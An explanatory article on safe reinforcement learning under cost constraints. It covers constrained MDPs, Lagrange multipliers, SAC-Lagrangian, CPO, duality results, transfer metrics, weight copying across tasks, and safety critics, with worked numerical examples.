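# Transfer learning and function approximation in safe reinforcement learning under constraints

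## The constrained learning problem and what transfer means in it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and arrives in a new state. Its policy is the rule that maps states to actions, or to probabilities of actions, and the agent learns by changing this policy to increase the total reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, to represent harm or the risk of harm, such as a collision, an overheated motor or a dropped call in a mobile network. The agent must earn reward while keeping the cost under a limit.

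An agent that learns by trial and error finds out which actions incur costs by taking them, so it may exceed such a limit while learning. Transfer learning is one way around this problem. The agent first learns where violations do no harm, typically in a simulator or a laboratory, and then uses part of what it learned in the environment where they do. In recent work, the part transferred usually consists of neural networks. Real problems have far too many states for a table with one entry per state, so researchers use function approximation, in which a parametric function, here a network, represents the policy, the predicted reward, the predicted cost or the environment itself. A network produces outputs even for states the agent has never visited, which makes transfer possible, but those outputs are not guaranteed to be correct.

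### The constrained Markov decision process

The usual model of the agent's problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and the dynamics, meaning the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to the next. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on the earlier history. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost function c and a cost budget d. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, write the agent's task as

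maximise over π: E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]  subject to  E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

Here π is the policy, and sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later rewards and costs. The expectation E averages over starting states, the policy's random choices and the dynamics. A policy is safe if it meets the constraint, and the agent looks for the safe policy with the highest expected reward. It starts without knowing the dynamics, the reward function or the cost function, and observes only the values it encounters along its path.

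A designer could instead subtract a fixed penalty from the reward whenever something bad happens. The trouble is that nobody knows beforehand which penalty produces an acceptable level of harm, and Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025), in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, count the engineering effort this takes as a reason to prefer constraints. In a CMDP the designer states the limit and the algorithm looks for the penalty. Writing R(π) for the expected reward and C(π) for the expected cost, the Lagrangian form of the problem is

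max over π, min over λ ≥ 0:  R(π) − λ (C(π) − d)

The minimum over λ enforces the constraint. If a policy exceeds the budget, raising λ lowers its score without limit. If it stays under the budget, its score is lowest at λ = 0, where the penalty vanishes. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes this Lagrange multiplier as a learned penalty weight on violations, which training raises while the cost is over budget and lowers while it is under.

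In deep reinforcement learning, one neural network, the reward critic, estimates reward and another, the cost critic, estimates cost. The Lagrange multiplier sets how heavily the cost counts against the reward. Bista's textbook gives the example of a drone that relays network traffic. Flying to a crowded spot at high power earns 5.2 more reward than the policy's average action but adds 1.4 more latency cost. With a multiplier of 4, its net value is 5.2 − 4 × 1.4 = −0.4. Hovering with a moderate allocation earns only 2.8 more reward than average but adds only 0.2 more cost, so its net value is 2.8 − 4 × 0.2 = 2.0.

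The best policy under a constraint may have to choose at random, as a problem with a single decision shows. An agent can do a job fast, for reward 10 and cost 4, or slowly, for reward 4 and cost 0. The budget for expected cost is 1. If the agent picks "fast" with probability p, its expected reward is 4 + 6p and its expected cost is 4p. The budget allows p = 0.25 at most, so the best safe policy has an expected reward of 5.5. An agent that could not randomize would have to pick "slow", for a reward of 4.

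The multiplier in this problem is 1.5. With this value, "fast" scores 10 − 1.5 × (4 − 1) = 5.5 and "slow" scores 4 − 1.5 × (0 − 1) = 5.5, so the agent is indifferent between them. With a smaller multiplier it would always choose "fast", and with a larger one always "slow". Every mixture of the two also scores 5.5, so the budget is needed to determine p = 0.25. The multiplier also gives the reward gained per unit of extra budget. With a budget of 2 instead of 1, the agent could play "fast" half the time and earn 7, which is 1.5 more.

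Randomising is normal for constrained problems, although an ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that does not randomise. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2015), a text on stochastic approximation algorithms, the optimal policy of a CMDP may need to randomise in as many states as there are constraints. *Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2016) gives an example with a 1% limit on risk, where choosing randomly between a path that is too risky and one that is needlessly cautious beats the best single path that respects the limit.

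*Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation of Multiple Markov Sources Under Constraints* (2024) proves that, for a remote estimation problem, the constrained optimum is either a deterministic policy or a random mixture of two deterministic policies. The proof relies on the fact that a solution of the penalised problem also solves the constrained one if the multiplier is positive and the cost equals the limit. The fast/slow policy meets both conditions, with a multiplier of 1.5 and a cost of 1.

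### Average limits, hard limits and limits during learning

The optimal fast/slow policy is safe by the definition above, yet one run in four has a cost of 4, which is four times the budget. An expected-cost limit permits this because the other three runs cost little enough to keep the average within the budget. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the cost represents, because low energy use in some runs can offset high use in others, but injury-free runs do not offset an injury.

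*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) sorts the constraints in the literature into seven formulations. Some limit the expected total cost, the expected number of visits to unsafe states, or the expected cost at each step. Others require a limit to hold with probability 1, either on the total cost of every run or on the cost of every step. A joint chance constraint, which caps the probability that a run ever enters an unsafe state, lies between these. Wachi and colleagues point out that stricter formulations usually lead to lower reward. In the fast/slow problem, for example, a limit of 1 on every run rules out "fast" and reduces the reward from 5.5 to 4.

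The formulations are closely related. Limiting the total cost of every run is equivalent to limiting the cost of each step to whatever remains of the budget. For example, with no discounting, an agent that has used 0.6 of a budget of 1 may take only actions that cost 0.4 or less. A limit on an average can also limit a probability. The probability of entering an unsafe state at least once is at most the expected number of steps in unsafe states, so keeping that expected number at or below 0.01 keeps the probability of failure at or below 1%.

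*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces a limit on failure probability with a limit on expected cost. Over a run of T + 1 steps, each unsafe state has a cost of 1 − δ/(T+1) and each safe state has a cost of −δ/(T+1). If the expected total cost is at most 0, the failure probability is at most δ. This holds exactly without discounting and with a small error when γ is close to 1. The converse does not hold. With δ = 0.01, a robot that fails in 1% of its runs and spends 50 steps in the unsafe region each time meets the probability limit, but its expected number of unsafe steps per run is 0.5, fifty times what the expected-cost limit allows. The expected-cost limit therefore excludes some acceptable policies.

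Most work on transfer nevertheless uses constraints on expected total cost. Yang and colleagues accept a few unsafe actions in an episode (one run from start to finish). Zubia and colleagues use expected cost as a compromise between safety and performance, but they require it to be within the budget from every state, not just on average over starting states. Neither approach sets a hard limit on what happens in each state.

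Algorithms also differ in whether they guarantee a safe policy at the end of training or guarantee that every policy they try during training is safe. Wachi and colleagues list no theoretical guarantee of either kind for several of the most widely used methods, including constrained policy optimisation and the Lagrangian versions of standard policy-gradient algorithms. Bista warns that in practice a Lagrangian method can violate the limit while the multiplier is still adapting.

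Safety during learning is much harder to achieve than safety of the final policy alone. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) defines safe exploration to cover all intermediate policies as well as the final one. An agent cannot satisfy this definition by halting the experiment just before something goes wrong. A car one metre from a wall at full speed has not crashed yet, but no policy can save it. The agent must therefore avoid both failure and the states from which failure is inevitable, which requires some knowledge of the dynamics in advance.

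### Why safe learning needs prior knowledge

In *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL*, Huang, Yang and Liang (2022) conclude that an agent with no information about the system cannot have a high probability of avoiding all constraint violations from its first step. They therefore give their agent a baseline policy that is known to be safe and whose expected cost is at least κ below the budget.

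The SWEET algorithm can explore only if the baseline policy's expected cost is below the budget. The agent follows a reference policy but at t chosen steps takes a random action with probability ε. With total cost scaled to lie between 0 and 1, this adds at most εt to the expected cost. Two such steps with ε = 0.02 add no more than 0.04, which keeps the agent within budget if the baseline's expected cost is 0.1 below it. As the agent collects data, it estimates the dynamics and begins to allow other reference policies, but only those whose predicted cost, plus a bound on the prediction error, is far enough below the budget to allow for the random actions. Adding such a margin for uncertainty is known as pessimism.

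Huang and colleagues prove that with high probability SWEET never violates the constraint while exploring, both in tabular settings and when the dynamics have a simple low-rank structure. The proof needs a valid bound on the model's error, which a general neural network does not provide. It also takes the baseline as given. This is reasonable for many engineered systems, which already have a working controller, but that controller may be of little use for learning. In *A computationally lightweight safe learning algorithm* (2023), for example, a robot arm must reach a target without hitting an obstacle, and the trivially safe starting point is a controller that hardly moves the arm. *GoSafe* (2021), a method for safe learning on robots, addresses this by starting with parameters from a simulation or from expert knowledge.

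Data recorded elsewhere are another form of prior knowledge. Wachi and colleagues note that an agent that learns only from a fixed dataset can do no harm during training, because it takes no actions. The learned policy may still be unsafe, for instance if the data contain few examples of dangerous situations. Safety at the start depends on how well knowledge from the dataset holds in the new setting, as it does with knowledge from a simulator.

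### What transfers, and how the target can differ

*Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Lin et al., 2020) defines transfer as learning a policy for a target domain using information from both the target and one or more source domains. Learning from scratch is the special case with no source information. In safe reinforcement learning, the source is usually a simulator or an earlier task, and the target is the environment where constraint violations matter. In zero-shot transfer, the agent uses its policy in the target without training there, while other methods continue learning from a few target interactions or many.

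An agent can transfer a policy, a cost critic, features or a dynamics model. A policy specifies the agent's actions and needs no further computation. A cost critic estimates the cost of an action, which lets a different policy avoid the worst actions. The estimate is for taking that action and then following a particular policy, so it becomes less accurate as the agent's behaviour moves away from that policy. Features, the intermediate quantities that a network computes from raw observations, don't specify actions but can speed up learning a new policy or critic. A dynamics model predicts the next state, and the agent can use it to work out the consequences of a plan before trying it.

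How much transferred knowledge remains useful depends on what changes between the source and target tasks. Zhu and colleagues illustrate the possible changes with HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The target task may differ in the runner's allowed positions, allowed torques, reward, physics or starting posture. In constrained problems, the cost function and the budget may also differ. The table shows how each change affects transferred knowledge when everything else stays the same.

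| Change in the target | Transferred policy | Cost critic | Dynamics model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | As safe as before, perhaps useless for the new task | Valid for the policy behind it | Valid |
| Budget | Safe if the new budget is no lower | Valid; only the threshold moves | Valid |
| State space | Needs a mapping to the old states | Needs the same mapping | Needs a mapping that also preserves transitions |
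| Dynamics | May be unsafe | May be wrong | Wrong wherever the dynamics changed |
| Cost function | May be unsafe | Wrong wherever the cost changed | Valid |

A change of reward poses the least difficulty for safety, and Yang and colleagues build on this case. They show that a policy that is safe in the source task stays safe in the target task if both tasks have the same actions, the target's budget is at least as large as the source's, and a mapping from target states to source states preserves all information about future cost. A robot that has learned to avoid a hazard can then ignore the position of its new goal, which affects the reward but not the danger. The third condition matters most, because it requires the dynamics relevant to safety to be the same in both tasks. Zubia and colleagues regard differences in dynamics as inevitable in most applications. Such a difference between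 a simulator and a physical robot is called the sim-to-real gap.

Transfer can also make an agent perform worse than it would have without transfer, which is called negative transfer. *Transfer from Multiple MDPs* (2011) analyses an agent that adds recorded experience from source tasks to its own. The extra data reduce one kind of error but introduce another, which grows with the average distance between the source and target tasks. Negative transfer occurs when the added error outweighs the reduction. In a constrained problem, transfer may worsen the cost even when the reward looks good.

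### Four measures of transfer

Judging a transfer takes more than one metric, because an agent can improve on cost while getting worse on reward. Yang and colleagues use four metrics adapted from the general literature on transfer.

The **safety jump-start** measures how much closer to the budget an agent's expected cost is in the first episodes of target training when it uses transferred knowledge than when it learns from scratch. If the budget is 10, the agent from scratch starts at a cost of 40 and the agent with transfer starts at 15, the jump-start is 25. Reductions below the budget do not count, so a start at 4 gives a jump-start of 30, which is 40 minus the budget.

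The **time to safety** is the number of interactions an agent needs before its policy is safe, and transfer is measured by how much the transferred knowledge reduces that number. Zubia and colleagues consider a policy safe only from the point after which its cost stays within the budget, so a single episode that meets the budget by chance does not count.

The **return jump-start** is the corresponding head start in reward, and the **time to optimum** compares how long the agents take to reach their best performance. Yang and colleagues use these two metrics when both methods can learn without violations, because otherwise an agent could appear to lead in reward simply by violating the constraints.

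Published figures for the safety jump-start are not always comparable. Zubia and colleagues define it as a relative change and treat any cost below the budget as equal to the budget. In the example above, starting at 15 instead of 40 gives (15 − 40)/40 = −0.625. Helpful transfer is therefore negative under their definition and positive under that of Yang and colleagues.

The safety measures should also be read alongside the reward measures. An agent that does nothing is safe in many environments and would get a perfect safety jump-start, but as Zubia and colleagues observe, a new learner can learn nothing from it. *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* (2022) likewise notes that no single metric captures every aspect of interest in transfer.

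### Why a constrained optimum has no slack

Suppose the agent in the fast/slow problem learned its policy in a simulator, and in the real environment "fast" costs 8 instead of 4. Rewards, actions and budget are unchanged. The agent still chooses "fast" with probability 0.25 and earns 5.5, but its expected cost is now 0.25 × 8 = 2, twice the budget. The policy was exactly optimal for the simulator, so the training was not at fault.

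The safety jump-start would not reveal this problem. An untrained agent that picks either option with equal probability has an expected cost of 4 in the real environment, so the transferred policy has a jump-start of 2 even though it breaks the limit from the first episode. A positive jump-start means less harm than learning from scratch, which is a weaker property than safety.

Training with a budget of 0.5 would have prevented the violation. The optimal policy in the simulator would then choose "fast" with probability 0.125, and at the real cost of 8 its expected cost would be exactly 1. The reward would drop from 5.5 to 4.75. This loss of 0.75 can be calculated in advance by multiplying the half unit of slack by the multiplier, 1.5.

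The difficulty is general, because whenever the multiplier is positive the optimal policy uses its whole budget, and any mismatch that raises its cost puts it over the limit. The optimal policy leaves room for error only when the budget does not bind. With a budget of 5, for example, the agent would always play "fast" at a cost of 4, and the real cost could rise by a quarter before it exceeded the budget. When the budget does bind, the designer has to create slack deliberately and needs some bound on the mismatch to know how much is enough. Half the budget was enough here only because the cost doubled. If the cost of "fast" had tripled to 12, the cautious policy would have cost 1.5 and broken the limit too.

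## Training from scratch and from copied weights

An agent that learns a constrained task from scratch has to estimate the rewards and constraint costs of its actions while it searches for the right multiplier. Early estimates are poor and the multiplier usually starts at zero, and either alone can make the agent violate the constraint. Copying the weights of a previously trained network is the simplest way to try to skip this phase.

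### SAC-Lagrangian

SAC-Lagrangian adds constraints to soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning algorithm that rewards the agent for random behaviour so that it keeps exploring. Ha and colleagues introduced it in 2020 for robots learning to walk, with a limit on the cost at each time step. Yang and colleagues use it with a limit on the expected total cost.

The agent stores the state s, action a, reward r, cost c and next state s′ of each step in a replay buffer. To learn, it draws a random batch of stored steps and makes four updates.

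The first update trains the reward critic, a network Q_r(s, a) that predicts the total discounted reward after taking action a in state s. The algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between this prediction and the target r + γ[Q_r(s′, a′) − α log π(a′|s′)], where a′ is an action that the current policy would choose in s′. The term −α log π(a′|s′) is the bonus for randomness, and the designer fixes its coefficient α or the algorithm tunes it.

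The second update trains the cost critic Q_c(s, a) in the same way, with costs in place of rewards and no bonus:

minimise ½ ( Q_c(s, a) − [ c + γ Q_c(s′, a′) ] )²

The third update changes the policy network so that it favours actions with a high net value:

maximise Q_r(s, a) − α log π(a|s) − λ Q_c(s, a)

The fourth update moves the multiplier by a step size η times the amount by which the predicted cost exceeds the budget:

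λ ← λ + η ( average Q_c(s, a) − d ), with λ never below 0

Implementations differ in this last step, and the difference matters when the cost critic is wrong. Yang and colleagues use the critic's prediction, as above. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, instead compares the budget with the cost measured over whole episodes.

### How the multiplier finds its value

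Suppose the agent in the fast/slow problem already knows that "fast" earns 10 at a cost of 4 and "slow" earns 4 at no cost, and always picks the option with the higher net value. It starts with λ = 0 and a step size of 0.1. It plays "fast", which exceeds the budget of 1 by 3, so λ rises by 0.3. After five such updates λ reaches 1.5, the value at which the two options tie. The five policies before that point each cost four times the budget.

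The agent then starts switching between "fast" and "slow". If it plays "fast" at the tie, λ jumps to 1.8 and "slow" becomes the better option. "Slow" is 1 under budget, so λ falls by 0.1 per update and returns to 1.5 after three updates, when the cycle begins again. One policy in four is "fast", so the average cost over the cycle is exactly 1. Neither policy is optimal, though, since "fast" costs 4 and "slow" earns only 4. A step size of 0.01 would narrow the swings in λ, but the first climb would then take 50 updates instead of five, each at a cost of 4.

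SAC's bonus for randomness smooths the switching. With α = 1, the agent plays "fast" with probability 1/(1 + e^(4λ − 6)), which falls gradually as the multiplier λ rises. The multiplier settles at about 1.77, where this probability is one quarter.

In a realistic task, the right multiplier also changes during training, because the agent keeps discovering new behaviour. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a wide circle without leaving a narrower safe region. A method that adjusts the multiplier gradually kept the cost roughly within the limit until about iteration 350. Then the robot learned to run, and the cost spiked before the multiplier could adjust. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept a simpler robot within the limit but could cut its reward substantially.

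### Errors in the cost critic

Suppose the agent no longer knows the true costs, and its cost critic predicts 3 for "fast" instead of 4. The two options now tie at λ = 2, and the multiplier stops changing when the predicted cost equals the budget, which happens when the agent plays "fast" one time in three. The true cost is then 1.33, a third over budget. A designer who looks only at the critic would miss this, because the predicted cost is exactly 1 and the reward has risen from 5.5 to 6.

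The opposite error is safer. If the critic predicts a cost of 5, the agent chooses "fast" one time in five, which gives a true cost of 0.8 and a reward of 5.2.

Updating the multiplier from measured costs removes the bias in this example. The agent still misjudges "fast", but λ keeps rising until the measured average cost is 1, so the agent ends up choosing "fast" a quarter of the time. This correction requires real episodes in the target environment, so it isn't available to an agent that must be safe from its first episode there.

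Errors of this kind come from two properties of the critic's training. One is bootstrapping, meaning that the critic's target contains its own prediction for the next state. An error in that prediction enters the target for the current state, and then the targets for earlier states along the path. If the network underestimates each target by 0.01 and γ is 0.99, the errors add up to 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, a hundred times the single-step error.

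The replay buffer covers only some of the actions the agent might take. The policy update searches all actions, including those without data, for high predicted reward and low predicted cost, so it tends to find actions whose cost the critic underestimates. If the agent takes such an action, it incurs the true cost, and the new data correct the prediction. The agent avoids actions whose cost the critic overestimates, so those errors can persist. Online learning therefore tends to correct underestimates, which are the dangerous errors, but only after a constraint violation each time.

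The problem gets worse when most of the data come from a different policy than the one being trained, as often happens in transfer. Yang and colleagues warn that the critics may then diverge. They relate this to the "deadly triad", the known instability of combining function approximation, bootstrapping and data from another policy.

### What duality guarantees

Even with perfect critics, it isn't obvious that adjusting the penalty weight λ on cost leads to the best safe policy. For a given λ, let D(λ) be the highest value of R(π) − λ (C(π) − d) over all policies. D(λ) is never below the best safe reward, because the second term never lowers the value of a safe policy. The method minimizes D(λ) over λ, and the duality gap is the difference between this minimum and the best safe reward.

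In the fast/slow problem, D(λ) is the larger of 10 − 3λ and 4 + λ. Its minimum, reached at λ = 1.5, is 5.5. The best safe reward is also 5.5, so the gap is zero. If the agent could not randomise, the best safe reward would be 4 but the minimum would still be 5.5, so the gap would be 1.5.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the gap is zero even though the problem is not convex in the policy. The result holds when rewards and costs are bounded, at least one policy stays strictly within the budget (Slater's condition), and the agent can choose any probability distribution over actions in each state.

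The proof represents a policy by its occupation measure, the discounted share of time it spends on each state-action pair. Expected reward and expected cost are both linear in this measure, and any mixture of two occupation measures is the occupation measure of some policy. For any weighted average of two policies' results, some policy therefore achieves that average in both reward and cost. This makes the best reward a concave function of the budget, so each extra unit of budget raises the best reward by no more than the last. A standard theorem then gives a duality gap of zero.

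A neural network can't represent every policy, so Paternain and colleagues also bound the gap for a rich but limited class. They suppose that the class contains, for every policy, a close substitute whose action probabilities differ by at most ε in total in any state. The loss is then at most

(B₀ + λ B) ε / (1 − γ)

where B₀ bounds the reward of a step, B bounds its cost and λ is the multiplier of a slightly stricter problem. With both bounds equal to 1, λ = 1.5, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 2.5, when the total reward could be as high as 100.

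The condition on ε is harder to meet than it looks because most networks in the literature, as Paternain and colleagues concede, output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. For example, such a policy can't split its probability between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right without also giving some to the actions in between.

They tested the effect in a grid world where the shorter route to the goal crosses an unsafe bridge and the agent must avoid it with 99% probability. When they computed the best policy exactly for each multiplier, the gap effectively vanished. When they took only one policy-gradient step per multiplier update, the gap shrank more slowly and, as their theory predicts, only to near zero. Forcing the policy to treat groups of neighbouring cells alike widened the gap, and with the coarsest grouping the agent failed to learn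 the task.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes from the theorem that constrained learning is no harder than ordinary reinforcement learning, apart from the relatively simple task of finding the multiplier. That is true of the optimal value, but the theorem doesn't make any policy safe during the search, and it assumes fixed dynamics. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example where the duality gap is positive when the constraint must hold for a range of possible dynamics, and zero when that range shrinks to a single value. An agent that must be safe under uncertain dynamics, as in much of transfer, therefore can't rely on the theorem.

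### Constrained policy optimisation

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), introduced by Achiam and colleagues, is designed to keep every policy during training close to the cost limit. Each update looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward among those that meet the limit and differ little from the current policy. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, may average at most δ over states. Within this "trust region", data from the current policy still give a usable estimate of the new policy's cost. CPO doesn't carry a multiplier from one update to the next.

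Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy's expected cost is at most

d + √(2δ) γ ε_C / (1 − γ)²

ε_C is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, that results from using the new policy for one action and the old policy afterwards.

The bound's usefulness depends on the discount factor γ. With δ = 0.01, ε_C = 0.1 and a cost of at most 1 per step, the policy can exceed the budget by at most 1.27 at γ = 0.9, where the highest possible total discounted cost is 10. At γ = 0.99 the bound allows an excess of 140, which rules out nothing because the total discounted cost can't be more than 100.

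The proof also assumes that the algorithm solves each update exactly, using true averages, and that the trust region contains a policy within the limit. The practical version estimates the averages from samples and uses linear approximations. When it finds no acceptable policy nearby, it takes a step aimed only at reducing cost. For a further safety margin, Achiam and colleagues increase the cost by a learned estimate of the probability that the agent will soon enter an unsafe state.

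In simulated running and collecting tasks, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) kept the cost close to the limit throughout training, and did so more reliably than the method that gradually adjusts a multiplier. CPO also avoided the need to choose a fixed penalty. On the four-legged robot, a penalty of 1 led to very high costs, while with a penalty of 5 the agent never learned to earn any reward.

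The trust region keeps a safe policy from becoming unsafe quickly, but it also slows the recovery of a copied policy that starts far over the limit.

### Learning from scratch on the standard benchmarks

Researchers mostly compare these algorithms on a few families of simulated tasks. In Safety Gym, which OpenAI researchers released in 2019, a robot moves across a flat map towards a goal while avoiding hazards and fragile objects. It senses them only through their relative positions, and in the version that Yang and colleagues use, each unsafe interaction adds a cost of 1. Safety-Gymnasium (2023) offers a common set of similar tasks, including some in which walking and running robots must obey a speed limit.

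CRAX rebuilds and extends such tasks on software that runs entirely on a graphics processor. Its peak speed is 25 to 180 times that of Safety-Gymnasium on the same hardware. CRAX has eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty, with a cost limit of 25 per episode. Tomilin and colleagues normally train each agent for 500 million steps and repeat each run with ten random seeds.

Most of the algorithms compared build on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns only from the current policy's data and limits the size of each update. PPO-Lagrangian adds a Lagrange multiplier for the constraint. PPO-PID adjusts the multiplier with a controller that also responds to how fast the cost is changing, and P3O raises a penalty while the agent is over the cost limit. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) introduced FOCOPS, which first computes the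 best constrained update without regard to the policy network and then fits the network to it. Like CPO, FOCOPS has an approximate bound on constraint violations during training.

When trained from scratch, PPO-Lagrangian ended within the limit in 23 of the 24 combinations of task and level, but had the highest reward among the safe methods in only two. P3O had the highest safe reward in eight but kept to the limit in only 71% of the combinations. Tomilin and colleagues tried SAC-Lagrangian on four of the easiest tasks, and it ended within the limit on all of them. On two it was needlessly cautious, with costs of 5.4 and 0.4 against the limit of 25.

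Final scores don't show constraint violations during training. On the easiest version of a task in which a humanoid must walk below a speed limit, PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID, P3O and FOCOPS all finished within the budget, but all except FOCOPS exceeded it during training. P3O's excess, averaged over all of training, was larger than the budget. Wherever PPO-Lagrangian or PPO-PID exceeded the budget, PPO-PID had the smaller violation, as expected of a method designed to damp the multiplier's overshoot.

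### Copying the weights

Copying weights means training a network on the source task and starting target training with its parameters instead of random ones. Tomilin and colleagues tested two ways of doing this on the hardest level of four tasks.

In their transfer test, they first trained ordinary PPO on the hardest level for half of the allowed steps, ignoring cost. They then used its parameters to initialise a safe algorithm, which trained on the same task for the other half. In their curriculum test, a safe algorithm trained on the three levels in order, keeping its parameters between levels and spending a third of the steps on each. They compared both with training directly on the hardest level.

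The table gives their results, along with the cost of an unconstrained PPO policy after a full training run.

| Task, hardest level | Cost of unconstrained PPO (limit 25) | Curriculum | Copied unconstrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal: reach goals among hazards | 192.7 | No improvement | No improvement |
| Reacher Reach: move a two-link arm past hazards | 105.6 | Better for all methods except PPO-PID | All methods except FOCOPS over the limit |
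| Humanoid Height: move forward under a low ceiling | 53.8 | Improvement | No benefit |
| Walker Pathway: walk without stepping on hazards | 36.7 | Improvement | Improvement |

The failure on Reacher Reach is a clear case of negative transfer. PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and P3O all stay within the limit on this task when trained from scratch, with costs between 20.8 and 23.6. Tomilin and colleagues suggest that unconstrained policies struggle to adapt for safety there. The copied agents also had only half as many steps of constrained training to learn about cost, which may have contributed. It is unclear why FOCOPS avoided this failure, but it already did well on this task from scratch, with a reward of 125 against 18.5 for PPO-Lagrangian.

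On Walker Pathway, by contrast, agents trained from scratch were too cautious. PPO-Lagrangian reached a reward of 2,076 at a cost of 14.8, compared with 11,024 at a cost of 36.7 for unconstrained PPO. Agents with copied weights could already walk and made better use of the cost budget. The unconstrained policy was also closer to the cost limit here than on the other tasks, so there was less to unlearn. Four tasks are too few to establish such a pattern, and results on Walker Pathway are noisy. Even with ten seeds on its easiest level, the 95% confidence interval extends about 30% of the mean to either side.

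The transfer test gives little evidence about the effect of a mismatch between source and target, because the two were the same task. The agent had to overcome the way the source policy was trained. A policy trained without constraints is the best policy for λ = 0. In the fast/slow problem, that policy always plays "fast" and has a cost of 4, while an untrained agent that picks at random has a cost of only 2. Copying the policy therefore gives a safety jump-start of −2, and the multiplier still has to rise all the way from its starting value.

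Tomilin and colleagues compare final results, and their test was also not designed to show whether copied weights make the start of training safer. The unconstrained phase took place in the target task, so its violations would have counted in a real task. The test shows that skill learned without constraints sometimes helps a safe learner and sometimes leaves it unsafe.

The curriculum comes closer to testing weights trained under a constraint, and it helped on three of the four tasks. Part of the benefit may come from learning to move before the constraint matters. On the easiest levels of Walker Pathway and Humanoid Height, even unconstrained PPO stays within the limit, so the agent can first learn to walk or crouch while the cost constraint has almost no effect. The reward function also stays the same across levels.

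Yang and colleagues tested copied weights when the reward changes. They pre-trained SAC-Lagrangian and CPO under the cost constraint with a reward for moving around, then continued training in Safety Gym with a reward for reaching a goal. Copying the weights brought no safety benefit over learning from scratch and sometimes made matters worse. SAC-Lagrangian had particular difficulty, which they connect to its reward critic having been trained on the old reward.

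Their theorem that a safe policy stays safe when only the reward changes applies to a policy that the agent leaves alone. Here the agent keeps training the policy, so this result doesn't contradict the theorem. Suppose the agent in the fast/slow problem copies both its safe policy and its multiplier of 1.5, and the reward for "fast" then rises from 10 to 16. The right multiplier is now 3. At 1.5, the penalty on "fast" is too small to offset its higher reward, so a greedy agent drops its safe policy at the first update and plays "fast" for five updates in a row, each at four times the budget.

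## Reusing a learned predictor of failure

An agent that copies a safe policy and keeps training it on a new reward can lose the safe behaviour within a few updates. One way to prevent this is to transfer a predictor of failure separately from the policy. The agent trains the predictor in the source task. In the target task, it rejects actions that it predicts will lead to failure while its policy learns to earn the new reward.

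Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) introduced this approach in *Learning to be Safe* and called it SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning). Their premise is that failures are easy to recognise but hard to rule out in advance. A designer can tell when a robot has fallen, but would struggle to list every combination of joint positions and speeds that leads to a fall.

### The safety critic and its filter

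The designer only has to supply a label I(s), which is 1 if state s is a failure and 0 otherwise. A failure ends the episode. The safety critic Q_safe(s, a) is a neural network that estimates the discounted probability of failure if the agent takes action a in state s. It should satisfy the Bellman equation

Q_safe(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) γ_safe E[ Q_safe(s′, a′) ]

where s′ is the next state and a′ the policy's next action. In a failure state the value is 1. In any other state it is the expected value one step later, multiplied by the discount factor γ_safe. Training works as it does for an ordinary cost critic. Without discounting, the value would be the probability of ever failing, because an episode contains at most one failure.

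The discount determines how early the critic warns of failure. By default, Srinivasan and colleagues set γ_safe to 0.7 and reject actions with a predicted risk above ε = 0.1. If the current policy is certain to fail in seven steps, the predicted risk is 0.7⁷ ≈ 0.08 and the filter allows the action. One step later, the risk is 0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12 and the filter rejects the action. The agent must then be able to recover within six steps.

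Pre-training takes place in a source task where failures do no harm. The agent learns with SAC, which rewards randomness, so it tries many actions, including bad ones. The risk of an action depends on what the agent does afterwards, and SAC's replay buffer still contains data from the poor policies at the start of training. A critic trained on the whole buffer would rate even a cautious action as dangerous, because reckless actions followed it. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic on recent episodes in which the agent already uses the filter. They also favour actions with a predicted risk just below the threshold, so that the data show where the boundary between safe and unsafe actions lies.

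The implementation departs from the theory by taking the next action a′ in the training target from the policy without the filter. An untrained critic predicts failure for most actions, so filtering with it would reject nearly all the useful ones. The critic therefore estimates the risk for an agent without a filter, which probably makes its estimates somewhat too cautious.

The filter sets the probability of every action above the threshold to zero and rescales the rest:

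π̄(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) if Q_safe(s, a) ≤ ε, and 0 otherwise

With continuous actions, the agent samples several candidate actions from its policy, discards those with too high a predicted risk, and picks among the rest, favouring those more probable under the policy. If every candidate is too risky, it takes the one with the lowest predicted risk. In the experiments, these fallback actions typically steadied the robot but limited its reward for the rest of the episode.

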